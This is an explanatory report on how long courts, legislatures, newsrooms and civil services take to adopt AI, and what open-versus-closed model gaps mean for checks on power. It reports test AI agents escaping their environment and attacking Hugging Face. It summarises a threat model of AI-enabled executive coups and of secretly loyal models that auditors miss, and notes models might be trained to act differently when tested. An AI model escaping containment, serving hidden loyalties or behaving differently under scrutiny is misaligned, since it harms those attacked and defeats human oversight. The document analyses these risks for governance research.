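# How long courts, legislatures, journalists and civil services take to adopt AI

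## What is adoption lag, and why does it matter for checks on power?

Adoption lag is the time between a new AI model becoming available and an institution using it routinely. It matters most for courts, legislatures, the press and civil services because these are checking institutions, meaning they can expose, restrain or reverse the acts of a powerful actor. The actors they watch now include AI companies and governments that use AI. A checking institution that adopts AI years later than those actors may keep all its legal powers and still fail to notice the conduct it is meant to check.

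### A case from 2026

In July 2026, several AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using files, programs or accounts.) Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own.

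Journalists were early to ask what had happened. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged their questions at a press round table that month, Fortune (2026) reported. On 3 August, Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026) reported that the cybersecurity committee of the House of Representatives wanted to hear from Sam Altman, the chief executive. In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI on 4 September. In her letter, published as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether incident reporting rules are adequate and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies still suffice. At the end of September, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI in a California court, seeking an order to keep its agents out of other people's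 computers. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. A Senate subcommittee also held a hearing at the end of September. Altman declined an invitation to testify, according to the subcommittee's chairman, quoted in Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026).

So three kinds of institution had acted within about eleven weeks, which is not slow. But the detailed technical accounts came from OpenAI and two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page post-mortem and the two firms published a 91-page analysis, Fortune (2026) reported.

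After the break-in, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events to analyse. Its security team first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, running on its own machines, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet. The Beijing laboratory Z.ai had released that model on 16 June, exactly a month before the disclosure, according to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*. Hugging Face, an AI company with its own engineers and hardware, thus put a new model to serious investigative use within weeks of its release. A judge or a committee clerk with the same events would first have to find out who could read them, with what software, and on whose authority.

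### The models and the institutions

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves) and run it. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so users send requests there and accept the developer's terms, including its filters. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, whether open or closed.

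The four institutions check power in different ways. Courts decide whether an act broke the law, and can compel evidence and order someone to stop. Legislatures question ministers and executives, control public money and change the law. The press cannot compel anyone, but it can publish what others would rather keep quiet, and often prompts the other three to act. Civil servants check power from inside government, which needs them to carry out its orders. They can refuse or report an unlawful order, and public auditors examine how the government spent its money. AI could help with all of this work wherever the obstacle is a large volume of documents or a technical question.

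### The exclusive-access argument

The best-known case for worrying about unequal tools is *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, an AI strategy research institute. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. This was far beyond the systems that existed at the time, but they noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

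They argue that if everyone had such capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. The danger therefore comes from the gap between the leaders' capabilities and everyone else's. They expect that gap to grow in two ways. First, the number of leading AI projects may shrink, since training costs are rising, a project that automates its own research could pull ahead of its rivals, and a government might merge projects on security grounds. Second, fewer people inside each project may have full access. Developers will restrict dangerous capabilities, but a chief executive or head of state may be able to demand an exemption, and once AI systems do the research, human researchers will no longer need the access they need today. A handful of people could then direct the labour of millions of expert systems, possibly without outsiders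 knowing how capable those systems are.

Some routes from there to a seizure of power are military, such as hacking automated weapons or secretly building them. The route most relevant to checking institutions is the "executive coup", in which a head of state removes the limits on the office one at a time. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes this as a long struggle between the executive and the institutions that oppose it. An executive who controls very powerful AI and denies it to opponents would have a large advantage in that struggle. AI could look for loopholes in constitutional safeguards, plan alliances and target propaganda. It could also take over the work of officials who might otherwise refuse an order or leak it.

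Auditors face a smaller version of the same problem. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that someone might train a model to secretly serve one person's interests, and that outside auditors would miss this because their AI was weaker than the audited company's. The audit would then fail as a check even though nobody had abolished it or bribed the auditors.

This argument is reasoned from premises and illustrated with invented scenarios, and past coups can neither confirm nor refute it. The paper counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and accepts that mature democracies rarely suffer them, but argues that this safety rests partly on the need for human cooperation, which AI could remove. A reader who finds a coup far-fetched can still accept that a company hiding a safety failure, or a ministry using AI to break its own rules, gains when the people investigating it have worse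 tools.

### Wide access as a safeguard

The remedy that follows is to share AI capabilities, which Forethought proposes doing selectively. It would spread strategic and general intellectual capabilities widely, if possible to the public. It would give hacking capabilities first to those who defend critical systems, and would have several government bodies oversee military ones. The recipients it names include auditors and the legislative branch.

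Supporters of open weights want to leave less to anyone's discretion. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, many technology companies argue that keeping advanced AI behind a few closed models leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers, and that public institutions could build on open models without training their own. The signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome, but their point about concentration does not depend on it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also lists as a benefit of release that more actors gain real influence over how AI is developed, evaluated and governed. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, said the July attack proved the need for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*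 (2026).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, disagrees in part. He thinks open weights merely shift power towards whoever has the most chips and computing capacity, and that institutions such as the court system can also decentralise power. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) summarises the exchange. The point about chips is serious, because two organisations with the same weights do not have comparable tools if one can run a million copies and the other ten. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei adds that nobody can withdraw weights after release, and doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

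The case for open weights as a check on power assumes that somebody able to restrain the powerful will use the models. Amodei's alternative assumes that courts can judge what AI companies do. Both depend on institutions keeping up with AI, but the argument for release usually leaves out the time between when a parliament could download a model and when it begins to use the model well.

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar says she wants legislatures, judges and investigative journalists to have excellent AI systems, so that the executive is not the only one with them. But she doubts that today's checks and balances, which evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, will keep working at AI speeds on their own.

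Even a steady delay in adopting AI may do growing harm. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that if AI progress is faster than linear, the US government will fall further behind in capability even if it stays a fixed time behind. If capability grows linearly, the gap stays the same. Suppose instead that the leader's capability doubles every year and an institution runs two years behind. When the leader is at 4 units, the institution is at 1, a gap of 3. Two years later they are at 16 and 4, a gap of 12. The ratio is still four to one, and because capability has no agreed unit, it is debatable whether the gap or the ratio matters more. The institution doesn't catch up by either measure while its delay stays the same.

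### From release to a working check

Institutions get AI capabilities later than the leading actor because of two delays. The first is release lag, the time between the leading actor having a capability and others being able to obtain an equal model. It begins before any public launch, because developers use new models internally first. For a newsroom willing to buy access from the developer, it ends when the developer starts selling access. Some institutions cannot rely on the developer, because their files are secret or because the developer is under investigation. For them, the lag ends only when an equally capable open-weight model is available. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones.

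Adoption lag starts where release lag ends. In a public body it usually contains most of these steps, though some can overlap:

1. Permission. Somebody with authority, perhaps a chief justice, a parliamentary administration or an editor, decides that staff may use AI and for what.
2. Purchase. The institution finds the money and signs a contract. Open weights cost nothing to download, but it still needs machines to run them on, or a supplier who has some.
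3. Security authorisation, the formal approval a system needs before a public body may run it on official data.
4. Training, in which staff learn what the tool does well and where it makes things up.
5. Routine use, when people reach for it in the ordinary course of their work. Adoption lag ends here.
6. Embedded use, when AI is part of the institution's regular procedures and no longer depends on the enthusiasm of individuals.

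Vaintrob names many of the causes of delay, including convoluted procurement, old computer systems, high security needs, scarce technical staff and officials who risk more by trying something new than they stand to gain. A reader commented on the LessWrong copy of *The AI Adoption Gap* that even a tool outsiders prepare in advance must still go through approval, procurement and training. This applies directly to open models. Downloadable weights may make security requirements easier to meet, since the data need never leave the building, but a judge's clerk would still need training to use them.

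AI use can be sanctioned, meaning the institution has approved the tool, or unsanctioned, meaning staff use their own tools without approval. Unsanctioned use can begin on the day a tool is released, which makes an institution look quicker to adopt AI than it is. An auditor who tries a chatbot at home still cannot lawfully give it confidential contracts, and a finding that relies on a forbidden tool may not survive a challenge.

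Approval also applies to a particular product at a particular time. Version lag is how far the approved model or type of tool is behind the newest one on sale. An institution can finish every step on the list and still have a large version lag.

The last step does not guarantee an effective check either. A check is effective when an institution can detect, judge and stop an abuse in time, and owning a tool does not ensure that. For example, Altman did not appear as a witness before the Senate subcommittee in September 2026, and giving the subcommittee the best AI model in the world would not have changed that.

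### Three adoption dates for one office

When an institution "adopted" AI depends heavily on how adoption is measured. For example, an imaginary national audit office with 400 auditors could count its adoption lag in months from the day a suitable model goes on sale.

| Month | What happens | Have ever used it | Use it weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Auditors experiment on their own phones, without approval | 50% | 5% |
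| 12 | Management gives permission and invites bids | 60% | 10% |
| 18 | The office signs a contract for the version that was on sale in month 12 | 65% | 10% |
| 22 | The security team authorises that version | 70% | 15% |
| 26 | Training ends | 85% | 50% |
| 40 | A new audit manual requires a model to screen every large contract, and an auditor to examine what it flags | 95% | 80% |

The date on which the office adopted the model depends on what adoption means. It is month 6 if half the staff must have used the model at least once, month 26 if half must use it weekly, and month 40 if use must be embedded. Each date is correct under its own definition, but the earliest and latest are nearly three years apart. There is also a version lag. If the maker released a better model in month 20, the one that the security team authorised in month 22 was already eight months behind.

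Suppose a survey in month 12 finds that 60% of auditors have used AI, only one in ten uses it weekly, and no audit procedure includes it. Any of these findings could become the headline. "Ever used" gives the highest figure but is the least informative measure. Among the same staff it can only rise, since an auditor who tried the model once and gave up still counts. Weekly use is the closest to adoption lag as defined above, but it doesn't show what staff use the tool for. An auditor who drafts emails with it every Monday is a weekly user, even if contracts are examined no better than before. Embedded use is the most informative about the institution's work, though a survey of individuals will rarely detect it because it appears in manuals, rules of procedure and budgets.

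## How long do institutions wait for the models themselves?

An institution that can buy access from a developer does not have to wait once a model goes on sale. One that needs open weights has to wait for an open model to match the closed one, which in 2026 took somewhere between two and ten months, depending on the model and the tests. Both waits start on the day the closed model became public, so they exclude the time when only its developer, and sometimes a few chosen partners, could use it.

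### Measuring the gap

The usual method takes an open model's score on a set of tests and finds the date when a closed model first reached that score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, a closed Anthropic model that had come out 64 days earlier, so it was 64 days behind on release. Results for other leading open models vary a good deal:

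| Open model | Developer's country | Weights public | Days behind on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

The gap is smallest on the day an open model is released, then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, but by then it was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

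An institution may need a model on any day of the year, so an average over many days is a fairer guide. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates one from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. In October 2025 it put the average gap at three months, and in May 2026 it put the average for the year so far at four months.

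The second figure depends on a lenient rule. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted the open model as caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's score has to be higher outright, the average gap is six months. The choice of rule therefore matters more than the apparent change since October.

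### Public and private tests

Open models trail closed models by longer on tests whose questions are secret. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open model did. Open models were about four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

One likely reason is that public questions spread online and can end up in a model's training data. Developers can also keep adjusting a model until its public scores rise, without making it much better at anything else. Epoch suspects that developers of open models do more of this, and accepts that its own average may be too low as a result. Lambert (2026) makes a similar point about public benchmarks in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. Nathan Lambert builds open models at the research institute Ai2 and calls himself one of their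 biggest advocates, but in February he thought the gap was holding at about six months and would most likely stay between six and nine.

Private tests may instead overstate how far open models trail closed ones, so the real gap may be somewhat shorter than eight to ten months. To keep their questions secret, some testers avoid sending them to a Chinese developer and run the open model through another hosting company, whose setup can make the model perform slightly worse. Some supposedly private tests are also partly exposed to the developers of closed models, which could raise those models' scores.

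The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model released in April 2026, to be about eight months behind the leading American models, which is at the lower end of that range. It tested the model on nine benchmarks, two of which it describes as held out and uncontaminated.

The private figure is probably the better guide for a court or an audit office, because their case files are unlikely to resemble a well-known public test. It is still rough, because most of these benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles. An open model could be closer to the frontier, or further from it, at finding an irregular payment in 3,000 invoices.

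### Cybersecurity

An institution investigating a break-in would care most about a model's cybersecurity skills. In October 2026, the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months between open-weight and closed models, depending on the kind of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a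 closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, but long investigations are more like the simulated attack than the short tasks.

AISI's earlier tests, on open models released between January and September 2025, had found a gap of six to ten months, so the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed. Elsewhere the direction is less clear. The 17-benchmark comparison found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and had grown since. After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, cut its estimate to perhaps three to five months. One strong release can move these figures by several months, so an institution planning a two-year project cannot count on the latest figure.

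### What a gap of some months means in practice

METR, a nonprofit research organisation that analysed July's attack on Hugging Face, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length defined by how long a person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that open models are about 4.4 months behind. It also estimates that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Together these give the ratio between the best closed and open models:

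2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. With an eight-month gap and the same doubling time, the ratio would be about 2.7.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, concludes that either kind of model is good enough for tasks under eight hours. That is reasonable for much of an institution's work, such as summarising a witness statement. But success half the time is a low standard for anything that will be used as evidence. And if a ministry has the better model and its auditor has the older one, the auditor may need to match the ministry on the long, complicated tasks where the two models differ.

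The institution also has to be able to run the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, far more than an ordinary office computer can hold. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. A small newsroom with one good computer should probably plan for a year's wait rather than Raschka's 93 days.

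### The time before release

All these gaps are measured from too late a date to capture the leading actor's full advantage. Raschka compares open models only with closed models that the public could use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch can only score models with enough public test results. Its May 2026 data include an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind, dated 8 May and marked as unreleased, but give it no score, so it could not affect the four-month average.

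AI companies rarely disclose how long they use a model privately before releasing it, but their announcements sometimes give a minimum. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so the company had some version of o3 for at least 117 days before customers could use the finished one.

Developers can also release a model only to chosen partners. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools on its own from start to finish. Trusted defenders given access through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, reported on 29 September that an open model now had strong abilities of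 the same kind. Anthropic's partners had a head start of about five months over users of open models.

This is close to what Forethought recommends for hacking capabilities. AISI also values the gap between closed and open models because it gives defenders time to prepare. But everyone outside the programme has to wait during those months, and in this case a company decided who could join. A parliamentary committee that wanted to know what Mythos Preview could do had to rely on those who had access.

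The British government was one of those. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. It could only know this about Mythos Preview because it had access to the model, which was not on general sale. Such access is useful for public safety and lets at least one public body verify a developer's claims. But AISI belongs to the executive, the branch that courts and legislatures are supposed to restrain. Early access helps governments catch up with AI companies, but it may also leave the institutions that restrain governments further behind them.

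These periods add up. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for three months and then limits it to partners for two. If an open model takes another four months after the public release to match it, institutions that depend on open weights are nine months behind the developer, although the published gap is four months.

Open models can also involve a short wait, between the announcement and the release of the weights. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights for 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). For those twelve days, an institution could use the model only by sending its data to a company running it.

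### When an institution needs open weights

A newspaper with a subscription may get a new closed model the day it goes on sale. An institution has to wait for open models to catch up only in the few situations where buying a closed model is impossible or unwise.

The seller may refuse the work, as happened to Hugging Face in July, which then switched to GLM-5.2. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Hugging Face therefore had to investigate OpenAI's agents with a model some months behind the frontier. But GLM-5.2 was unlikely to refuse the work. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, it refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or hazardous biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This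 rightly alarms safety researchers, because attackers could use the model for the same tasks.

A seller can also change a model or withdraw it. AISI lists control over access and the power to withdraw a model as safety advantages of closed models, and lists providers' inability to change or retire open models as a benefit of those. Both points are correct. An audit office that has spent a year validating one version of a model has a strong reason to want it to stay available.

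The hardest case is when an institution investigates the company that sells the model. A court hearing a claim against OpenAI could hardly send sealed evidence to OpenAI's servers for analysis. It could buy from a competitor without delay, though OpenAI might object that the competitor would gain from a ruling against it. The court would need an open-weight model only if both sides could not agree on a supplier of closed models, or if the evidence could not leave the building.

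### Bans on Chinese models

Institutions that do need open weights face a further problem, because the best open-weight models come from China and some governments restrict them. In February 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems. At about the same time, Taiwan barred its government agencies from using DeepSeek.

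The Australian order named one company, so it did not cover Moonshot or Z.ai, though a security officer who has just removed DeepSeek may be slow to approve Moonshot's Kimi. A ban on an app also differs from a ban on a model's weights, which governments can customise and run on their own systems, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) points out. Running the weights locally addresses the worry about data reaching China, but not the possibility that the developer trained the model to behave differently in certain circumstances, which testers might miss.

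For an institution that excludes all Chinese models, Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026 imply a gap of 177 days instead of 93. Ergo's weights had been public for only two days on that date. The difference has been much larger. In Epoch's data from May, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, about eleven points below the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 and slightly below o3-mini, a closed model from January 2025. An office that had chosen gpt-oss-120b because it was American was using capabilities about sixteen months old.

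## How quickly have judges and courts taken up AI?

In December 2025, three years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, about three in five of the US federal judges who answered a survey had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but fewer than one in four used one every week. The survey is the main evidence on use, because other court systems tend to publish when they introduced AI rules and tools but not how often judges use the tools.

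### A survey of US federal judges

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, listed 1,738 active judges and randomly selected 502, sampling bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges at the same rate. They emailed the survey on 2 December 2025, and 112 judges had replied when it closed on 19 December. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, the researchers know of no earlier survey of a random sample of federal judges about AI.

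The survey named twelve AI products and asked judges how often they used each one at work. The table counts each judge by the product they used most often.

| Use of AI in judicial work | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Daily or weekly | 25 | 22.4% |
| Monthly | 22 | 19.6% |
| Rarely | 22 | 19.6% |
| Never | 43 | 38.4% |

Sixty-nine judges (61.6%) had used at least one product. But when asked later what they used AI for, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of those judges had earlier reported using one of the products, three of them weekly. They may have made a mistake, or used AI so little that they didn't think it counted. The share of users was therefore either 61.6% or just under half, depending on the question.

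Judges preferred AI built into legal research services they already knew. The most widely used tools were Westlaw's AI research tools, which 38.4% had used, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6%. Only one judge in the survey had used Claude. Judges most often used AI for legal research (30%), then for reviewing documents (15.5%). Two had used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and two said they used it to make decisions.

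District judges, who hear most federal lawsuits against the government, used AI less than bankruptcy or magistrate judges. Nearly half (46.5%) never used it at work, and about 14% used it at least weekly. Only 43 district judges replied, so these figures are rough.

Each judge also decides whether and how clerks and interns in chambers may use AI. A third of judges permitted it, including 7.4% who encouraged it. Another 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. These categories did not always match practice. One judge who "formally prohibited" AI let clerks use it for research on Westlaw, and one who "permitted and encouraged" it was still waiting for the district to receive any approved tools.

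Roughly 61% of judges said their court administration had not offered AI training, or were not sure whether it had. Of those offered training, about three-quarters attended.

### The judges who did not reply

Only 22.3% of the sample answered, and how the other 390 judges use AI is unknown. If none of them had ever used it at work, the share of users in the whole sample would be:

69 / 502 ≈ 14%

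If all the judges who did not reply had used AI, the share of the sample that had used it would be 91%. For daily or weekly use, the share could be anywhere from 5% to 83%, depending on how the non-respondents use AI. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is far wider than the margin of error that Jaitley and colleagues report. That margin, about nine percentage points, covers only random sampling error. For a majority of the sample to have used AI, about 47% of the judges who did not reply must have used it.

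The bias could run in either direction. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to answer questions about it, while others may not have wanted to admit using it, even in confidence. Some non-users did respond, including four judges who ignored the questionnaire and instead sent an email saying that they don't use AI in their work.

The survey also can't show how fast use was growing, because there is no earlier survey of the same kind to compare it with. It shows only that a minority of respondents used AI weekly three years after ChatGPT's launch. *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026), a Bloomberg Law report from a lawyers' conference in March, describes federal judges trying AI for jury instructions and questions to ask at hearings, though they still trail the lawyers who appear before them. One magistrate judge had used it during a hearing to research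 a point that had just come up.

### Use at home and at work

Outside work, 38% of the judges used AI daily or weekly, compared with 22.4% at work. Many judges therefore know how to use a chatbot but either choose not to use it on cases or are not allowed to.

The judges' comments support both explanations. One wrote that approved AI tools in the judiciary "are basically nil", and another wanted to use the AI in Lexis or Westlaw but was not yet allowed. Others did not want to use AI in their work, including one who was happy to ask it for the high points of Malawian history but "won't go anywhere near it for deciding cases". Better access would speed up adoption in the first group but have little effect on the second.

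Part of the gap may come from how the questions were worded. The question about work listed particular products, while the one about private life asked about "AI" in general, and many judges counted the AI summaries at the top of a Google search. There is a moderately strong association between private and professional use, so familiarity probably helps, though it could equally be that judges who are comfortable with new technology use it everywhere.

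Private use of AI can also reach the courtroom in ways that no policy covers. One judge reported using no AI tools but having a spouse who uses them and "shares research findings with me".

### Judges who started early

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which supports state courts across the US, runs a consortium with the Thomson Reuters Institute. In October and November 2025, the consortium interviewed 13 state and federal judges in ten states for an hour each. NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI* reports that all 13 were using generative AI (AI that produces text or other content) and that all insisted a judge must make the final decision.

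Every judge interviewed uses AI, but the interviewers chose people they already knew to be early adopters, so the interviews cannot show how many judges use AI or how long a typical court takes to adopt it. They are more useful for showing how keen judges use it. The biggest benefit, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, was in administrative work such as planning training events and drafting speeches. Much of the use was therefore only loosely related to deciding cases, though some judges also used AI to summarise long filings or help with written work.

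One exception is a federal judge who describes, in the journal Judicature, trying generative AI on thousands of pages of evidence from a trial over a Texas election law. Advocacy groups and voters had challenged two dozen of the law's provisions, so the court was acting as a check on the state legislature, and the volume of evidence was one of the obstacles it faced.

### Dates of permission and deployment

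Official dates show elapsed time better than surveys do. The table counts from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, when a capable chatbot first became available to anyone with an internet connection.

| Court system | Step | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | First guidance for judges, December 2023 | 12 |
| New Jersey | Trial of the courts' own tool with 11 people, early 2025 | 25–28 |
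| England and Wales | Secure chatbot on judges' devices, April 2025 | 28 |
| US federal courts | Interim guidance, July 2025 | 32 |
| New York State | Interim policy, October 2025 | 34 |

Judges in England and Wales waited a year for guidance on AI and another 16 months for a secure tool. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) announced that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was available on judges' devices. The guidance suggested using AI to summarise documents and handle emails, but recommended against it for legal research or analysis. An updated version replaced it in October 2025, and a position statement on how judges use AI followed a year later.

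The official view of what AI is good for has changed quickly. In June 2026, the Ministry of Justice announced a trial of AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, as Scottish Legal News' *England* reported. The assistants are meant to analyse case material, identify cases that are ready for trial and do legal research. Fourteen months earlier, the judiciary's guidance had advised against using AI for legal research.

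All judges in England and Wales now have access to a secure version of Copilot, according to Rozenberg's *Judging AI*, but access is weak evidence of use. Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, uploads each finished judgment to the secure chatbot and asks for inconsistencies, as he explained in Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reports that some judges also use AI informally, outside any pilot or evaluation, so some use may have begun well before the official dates.

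*Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* (Rose, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, was still warning against a system in which leading law firms use the latest AI while the courts are "stuck in the analogue age". But two and a half years from ChatGPT to a chatbot for every judge is fast compared with earlier court technology. Briggs (2026), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, said in a lecture that the digitisation of the English courts began around 2010 and is still incomplete. Senior barristers in his own court generally still use paper.

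New Jersey's courts are the clearest American example of moving from rules on AI to widespread use. Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* reports that they began exploring generative AI in 2023 and built an internal tool on a commercial model that only court users can access. Most of the delay came before the trial, which started with 11 people in early 2025 and grew to more than 2,000 users by 2026. That figure includes court staff and doesn't measure weekly use.

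New York's courts formed a committee in April 2024 and took 18 months to produce an interim AI policy, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* (2025). Judges in Cook County, which includes Chicago, had not been cleared to use AI when Law360 spoke to one of them in 2026, and she did not know whether her colleagues were using it anyway.

### Each judge decides

Courts mostly can't order judges to use a new tool the way a company can order its staff to. Judicial independence protects judges from instructions about how to decide cases and, in practice, gives them wide control over how they work. Courthouses, and sometimes individual judges, therefore adopt AI one at a time.

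The US federal courts' administrative office set up a task force on AI in 2025 and sent interim guidance to all judges on 31 July, with a permanent policy to follow. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that the guidance allows experimentation, warns against delegating decisions to AI, and encourages each court to define which tasks its locally approved tools may perform. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, told Law360 that the system has 94 districts with "basically 94 independent IT departments". Judges have responded by teaching each other, and Rodriguez helped found a judges-only consortium that has 325 members.

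State courts can be just as divided. California's statewide rule lets individual courts prohibit generative AI, and by May 2026 only about a dozen of the 51 courts that answered a news organisation's questions were using AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*.

Because judges are independent, nobody can impose a tool on all of them at once. This makes courts slow to adopt even a good tool, but it also protects their role as a check on government. The English trial, for example, comes from a government ministry, so the executive would be choosing software for judges who try the state's own prosecutions.

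Rules that bind everyone take even longer. A federal committee began considering AI-generated evidence in 2023, and in August 2025 it published a proposed rule on machine-generated opinions that a party offers without an expert witness to explain them. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November 2026 the judiciary's rulemaking on AI had stalled and officials were close to shelving it. Courts will need some way to handle such evidence in disputes about what an AI system did, whether or not their judges use AI.

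### Confidential files and AI companies in court

Judges handle sealed evidence, the identities of children and victims, and their own half-formed views of a case. Under the English guidance, judges in England should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". The need for confidentiality explains why they waited for a secure chatbot and why several American judges in the survey were waiting for one.

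Security against outsiders doesn't protect a court when its AI supplier is a party to the case. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, point out that the company must not be able to read the judge's prompts and adjust its legal strategy. They also worry that a company could recognise judges and give them a tamer product than other users get. They cite Uber, which identified police and regulators and showed them a fake version of its app with cars that never arrived.

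A court can avoid the supplier by running its own model. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing one for sentencing, trained on internal court data, at a cost of more than $7 million. Ho and Martin doubt that American courts, which are short of staff and struggle even to manage documents, could do the same. A court that did would also have to accept that open models lag behind closed ones. Ho and Martin prefer a secure site, run by the judiciary, where judges can compare several companies' models under contracts that prohibit the companies from keeping the data. Stanford University runs a similar site for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers and spends tens of thousands of dollars a month on the models.

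In January 2025, the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) opened a small, private AI test platform for judges and court staff (*AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff*, 2025). The platform lets judges learn about AI, but it doesn't give them an approved tool for live cases.

### Reasons, and two orders withdrawn in 2025

A judge normally has to give reasons for a decision, so that the parties can see why they won or lost and can appeal. If AI wrote the reasons, they may not be the judge's actual reasons. Written reasons also cite cases and quote documents. Language models sometimes invent citations and quotations, and the losing side has a strong incentive to check them.

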